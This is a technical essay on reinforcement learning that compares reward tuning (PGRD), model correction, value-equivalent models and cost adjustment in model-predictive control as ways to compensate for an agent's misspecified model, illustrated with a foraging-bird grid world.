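The matrix (I − γP)⁻¹, which converts small changes in a table reward into changes in the planner's scores, magnifies some changes far more than others. If the change in reward is 0.01 at every step of a plan, it adds up to 0.01/(1 − γ), or 0.2. If it alternates between 0.01 and −0.01, most of it cancels, leaving 0.01/(1 + γ), or about 0.005. These are the extremes, and their ratio is

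(1 + γ)/(1 − γ) = 1.95/0.05 = 39.

The ratio cannot exceed 39 at finite depths either, provided the best actions are the same at every depth. Without planning it is 1.

The matrix affects each gradient step twice, once in the gradient and again when the planner turns the new rewards into scores. In some models, the learning speeds of different combinations of scores therefore differ by a factor of 39², or about 1,500. The step size has to be small enough for the fastest combination, so the slowest ones barely change.

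The tuned step size fell from 2 × 10⁻⁴ at d = 0 to 3 × 10⁻⁵ at d = 2 and 2 × 10⁻⁵ at d = 6, which fits this explanation. But noisier gradient estimates at greater depths would also call for smaller steps. The limit of 39 is the same at d = 2 and d = 6, so it can't by itself explain why the deeper planner was slower. Poor conditioning can also arise with a correct model. Running deep planners with a correct map, starting from the same random rewards, would show how much of the delay came from the missing walls.

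The wrong map probably also caused some delay. Each meal tends to raise the bird's reward for eating at that spot. The planner then raises the score of every plan that ends there on the map, including plans that actually run into a wall. PGRD has to learn separately that each false shortcut doesn't work.

### Avoiding the places the model gets wrong

In the Dark Room and Windy World experiments, which Sorg and colleagues first published in 2010, a penalty for prediction error kept the bird away from squares that its model predicted badly. With the best weights, the bird earned 99% as much as the best agent that avoids those squares in Dark Room, and 98% as much in Windy World. With the objective reward, it earned only 15% and 41% as much.

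The reward has to distinguish errors in the model from randomness in the world. For each outcome the model predicts, the bird keeps a running average ρ of the model's errors. If the model gives an outcome probability p, the error is 1 − p when the outcome occurs and −p when it does not, and ρ moves a tenth of the way towards each new error. The penalty depends on ρ², averaged over the three things the bird predicts: its location, the worm's location and its own hunger.

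If a move succeeds 90% of the time and the model predicts exactly that, the error is 0.1 nine times out of ten and −0.9 the tenth time, so ρ stays close to zero on average. But suppose the model gives the bird an even chance of leaving the dark room at the top, and the bird comes out at the bottom ten times in a row. If the model doesn't change during those ten tries, ρ falls from 0 to about −0.33, and the penalty grows.

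The exact weights mattered little, as the results with rounded weights show:

| Weights from | Objective reward | Prediction error | Rarely tried actions | Return in Dark Room | Return in Windy World |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Room | 0.267 | −0.963 | 0.047 | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Windy World | 0.219 | −0.975 | 0.048 | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Rounding | 0.25 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |

This approach keeps the planner useful because the bird still plans a route through squares the model predicts well. It works only if such a route exists. If the only way to the worm led through the dark room, a strong penalty would keep the bird from eating. Even in Sorg's Dark Room, the best route probably goes through the room. Sorg did not build the agent that could follow it, so we don't know how much worse the detour is.

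A penalty for prediction error might also have compensated for the walls missing from the map, since the map's prediction is wrong whenever the bird tries to walk through one. Sorg did not try it there. The returns above also don't account for the resources used in his search for the weights.

### Weak and strong mitigation

Bratman and colleagues distinguish two senses in which a reward can make up for an agent's limitations. In weak mitigation, the same agent achieves a higher objective return for the designer with some other reward than with the objective reward. This definition ignores the computation needed to find that other reward. In strong mitigation, a designer with limited computation does better by using part of it to learn a reward than by using all of it to plan with the objective reward.

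Let c be the computation available per decision, and let k be a setting of the planner, such as its depth. Strong mitigation holds at c if

max U(planner k with reward learning) > max U(planner k with the objective reward),

where each maximum covers only the settings that cost at most c. Reward learning uses some of the budget, so the agent that learns its reward often has to plan less.

In one test, a bird lived on a grid with three corridors. Every corridor had an endless supply of food at its end, worth 0.01 per bite, and one corridor also held food worth 1. After the bird ate the valuable food, more appeared in another corridor. A bird that planned only a few steps ahead could see a small reward nearby and miss a large one farther away. At a planning depth of d = 5, all five reward-learning methods earned more over 20,000 steps than planning with the objective reward. An agent that had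 the best reward from the start earned even more.

Bratman and colleagues then varied the planning depth from 3 to 11 and measured computing time. With less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision, the designer did better with a shallower planner that learned its reward. With more time, a deeper planner with the objective reward did better, and at depth 11 it acted optimally.

Experiments in two larger foraging worlds are more relevant to a poor model. In both, the agent planned with UCT, which simulates a limited number of trajectories. In one world UCT had a correct model, and reward learning with PGRD did better when the agent had less than about 8 milliseconds per decision. The other world had dark rooms between the corridors, and the model relied on the false assumption that the bird's current observation was enough to predict the next one. In that world PGRD did better below about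 2 milliseconds per decision.

Reward tuning can therefore be worth the computation even when the model is fixed and wrong. But these results don't suggest that it becomes more valuable as the model gets worse, because its advantage ended at a smaller budget in the world with the wrong model. The two worlds also differ in layout, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Bratman and colleagues compared reward learning with more planning, but not with improving the model or with learning a policy directly at d = 0, the method that did best in the experiment with the missing walls. An agent can therefore pass their test for strong mitigation and still do worse than one that discards its planner. The test limits computation per decision, but not the number of steps the agent needs to learn. Slow learning still lowered the measured return, because the 20,000-step runs included the learning period.

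Weak mitigation may be enough for some designers. Bratman and colleagues point out that a search that takes a lot of computation can be worthwhile if the agent then uses the reward for a long time.

### Learning a better model

The missing walls were easy to learn because a table of outcome counts can represent them. A model is harder to improve when its family is misspecified, meaning that no setting of the parameters matches the world.

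*Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives a guarantee for this case. The agent alternates between gathering data and refitting its model, using an online learning method whose average error approaches that of the best model in the family. This leads to a near-optimal policy if the agent also gathers data from the states a good policy would visit and some model in the family fits the data well, even if the real system is not in the family.

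A model that is accurate one step ahead can still be useless for planning. Talvitie's *Model Regularization for Stable Sample Rollouts* demonstrates this with a miniature golf game on a screen of 20 by 3 pixels. The agent chooses when to hit a ball towards a pit that a sliding cover sometimes closes. The model predicts each pixel from a window of neighbouring pixels. When the window is seven pixels wide instead of nine, the model sometimes draws a stray pixel beside the ball. The next prediction starts from this faulty image, so the errors multiply, and soon the predicted screen no longer shows whether the ball gets across.

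The remedy is to train the model on its own mistakes. Talvitie replaced some of the earlier screens in the training data with screens the model had generated, but kept the real next screen as the target. The model learned to erase stray pixels, and planning became nearly perfect. The model was no more accurate on real screens than models trained only on real experience, but agents using those models did no better than chance.

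The method assumes a deterministic world. In a random world, an imagined screen can differ from the real one by chance, and training on the mismatched pair may teach the model something false. The foraging world is random because one move in ten fails.

### Fitting the reward to imagined states

Even a model that recovers from its mistakes may predict states that never occur. In *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, Talvitie (2018) asks what reward an agent should assign to these states. His example is a game in which a spaceship shoots at three targets. Each shot costs 1, a hit earns 10, and a hit on the bullseye earns 20. The shape of the explosion shows the kind of hit. If the model gets these shapes wrong, a reward function based on the correct shapes gives no reward for the predicted hits, so the planner doesn't shoot.

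Talvitie's method runs the model and the real game side by side with the same actions. At each step, it pairs the model's predicted state with the real game's reward, and it trains the agent reward on these pairs. The agent reward therefore comes to assign 20, the real reward for a bullseye, to the model's incorrect image of a bullseye hit.

Let s_t be the real state at step t and z_t the imagined one. For plans of T steps, the average error in a plan's value is at most

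Σ γ^(t−1) · E|R_O(s_t, a_t) − R(z_t, a_t)|, summed from t = 1 to T.

This bound doesn't depend on whether z_t resembles s_t, so the model's predicted states can be wrong as long as the agent reward gives them the right values. The planner's loss of return is at most 4/(1 − γ) times the error in those values, or 40 times at γ = 0.9, plus a term for the planner's own limits. The bound requires a deterministic world and plans whose actions don't depend on the states along the way, such as random sequences of actions.

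In the spaceship game, the planner simulated 50 random action sequences after each possible action and chose the action with the highest average return. When the model's window was too small to predict an explosion's shape, planning with the exact reward function failed. Talvitie then fitted the reward function to states generated by the model and also trained the model on its own predictions. The resulting agent performed about as well as one with a perfect model.

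The agent can learn such a reward at every step, whereas PGRD can learn only once its actions bring objective reward. Talvitie similarly argues that methods that optimize performance directly can make little use of new data while it is still unclear how to improve the policy.

His method would do less for the bird with the wrong map. That bird imagines walking through a wall to an ordinary square with a worm on it. Eating there brings a reward of 1 if the bird has really reached the square and 0 if it is still behind the wall. The imagined state is the same in both cases, so the agent reward can only be fitted to an average. Fitting rewards to imagined states therefore works best when the model's mistakes produce states that look different from real ones. PGRD can instead lower the reward for trying to walk through the wall, even though the objective reward for that step is correctly zero.

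### Choosing a model for the decisions it produces

A designer can also keep the objective reward and tune the model for performance. Joseph, Geramifard and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Misspecified Model Classes*, do this with recorded data. For each candidate model, their algorithm computes the best policy according to that model, then estimates the policy's real-world return by piecing together recorded transitions that resemble what the policy would have done. It changes one model parameter at a time and keeps the changes that raise the estimated return.

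This method works like PGRD but adjusts the model instead of the reward parameters. Its search can also stop at a local maximum, so Joseph and colleagues start it from many random models and from the model that fits the data best. With unlimited data and computation, the algorithm finds the model that performs best among those available. The models it found often performed better than the most accurate model on two standard test problems and on a real device that balances a plate in flowing water.

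Other methods train the model to be accurate only where errors would affect decisions, without measuring each model's return. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) calls two models value equivalent if they produce the same Bellman updates for a chosen set of policies and functions. A Bellman update adds the immediate reward to the discounted expected value of the next state. A planner that relies only on these updates produces the same results with either model, even if the models' predictions differ. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) relates the idea to an earlier method, value-aware model learning.

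That method penalizes the largest error in the expected value of the next state, over a chosen set of value functions. Suppose a square's value is γⁿ, where n is the number of moves from there to the worm, and the worm is at the end of the middle corridor. A model that confuses the middle squares of the top and bottom corridors makes no error in value, because both squares are four moves from the worm. A model that lets the bird walk through the wall from the end of the top corridor predicts a value of 1 instead of γ⁵, or 0.77. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) contrasts this method with models trained to reproduce whole images, which must also learn details unrelated to reward.

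*Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relates this penalty to the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far one has to move probability to turn the predicted distribution of next states into the true one. If values change by at most C per unit of distance between states, the squared error in value is at most C² times the squared Wasserstein distance. This bound depends on how one measures distance between states. The squares on either side of a wall are neighbours on the grid, but the bird needs five moves to get from one to the other.

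Recent work supports the general idea. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) reports that an agent's planning quality depends on the prediction errors that affect its decisions, and that irrelevant noise does not change its behaviour. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) describes methods that weight errors more heavily where the policy gradient is large or the value function is steep, and explains how to add such weights to its own training method.

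A model of this kind can be relied on only for the set of policies and value functions it was trained for. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that designers should declare this set before they judge a model's accuracy. Combining decision-aware training with PGRD is therefore risky, because each change in the agent reward changes the values that the planner computes, and errors that were harmless under the old reward may matter under the new one.

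### Adjusting the costs of a controller

Control engineers have an established method similar to reward tuning. When optimizing industrial plants in real time, they can adjust the cost function and leave the wrong model unchanged. Gros and Zanon extended this idea to model-predictive control. They warn that fitting a controller's model to data can make the controller perform worse if the model cannot match the real system.

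Their method can adjust the cost of each step, the cost of a plan's final state and the constraints on the state. These constraints need adjusting because a plan that is safe according to the model may be unsafe in reality. Limits on the controller's own actions, such as the maximum power of a motor, stay fixed. The designer starts with the original costs and constraints and lets reinforcement learning change them.

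The theorem that some costs give the optimal policy has a condition that is easy to miss in the foraging world. The model must not predict that the optimal policy leads to states whose optimal cost is infinite, such as forbidden ones. If the model wrongly predicts that the best action leads to a crash, the formula gives that action an infinite cost, and the theorem no longer guarantees that changing the costs can make the agent choose it.

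Gros and Zanon also have a reason, which does not apply to the bird, to keep a planner whose model is wrong. Engineers have a well-developed theory for checking whether a model-predictive controller is stable and respects its constraints, but much less theory for checking a policy stored in a neural network. If a machine can cause damage, such checks may justify slower learning.

The repairs offer different kinds of guarantee:

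| Method | What it adjusts | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| PGRD | Agent reward | Convergence for a fixed model, usually near a local optimum |
| *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* | Model | A near-optimal policy, if some available model fits well and exploration is good |
| Talvitie (2018) | Model, and reward in imagined states | A good policy in a deterministic world, if exploration is good, the planner is adequate and some available reward fits |
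| Joseph and colleagues | Model | The best-performing available model, with unlimited data and computation |
| Grimm | Training goal of the model | Correct Bellman updates for the chosen policies and functions, if the model is value equivalent |
| Gros and Zanon | Costs and constraints | Some setting gives the optimal policy, though learning may not find it |

### When reward tuning is a sensible choice

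Reward tuning makes the most sense when the designer cannot easily fix the model. The model may be a deliberate simplification that keeps planning fast, or the agent's sensors may not distinguish the situations that matter. If the agent can correct the model by counting outcomes, that is likely to be quicker than tuning the reward. The bird, for example, could have learned where the walls were this way.

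The planner also has to contribute something despite its wrong model, which it can do when a few reward features are enough to guide it and the model is right about most of the world. When the bird could see the worm only from the worm's own square, planning with a tuned recency reward did better than not planning, even though the model was wrong. If the designer can use a separate reward for every observation and action, it is worth running PGRD at d = 0 first. If that agent learns just as well as the planner, the designer can drop the model, unless it is needed for something else, such as safety checks.

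PGRD needs to receive objective reward often enough to learn from it. A designer should therefore check how often the starting reward leads to success, even when it is the objective reward. A simulator helps if learning takes tens of thousands of steps, but it has to be more accurate than the agent's own model, or the tuned reward will make up for the wrong errors. A designer with such a simulator should also ask why the agent doesn't plan with it. Usually, the simulator is too slow to run at every decision.

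Tuning the reward suits an agent that has little time for each decision but will run long enough to benefit from the learning. The agent's model should also stay fixed after tuning, because correcting the model later can turn a good reward into a bad one. If the model is likely to change, the designer should keep tuning or choose a reward whose effect fades as the model improves, such as a penalty for prediction error.
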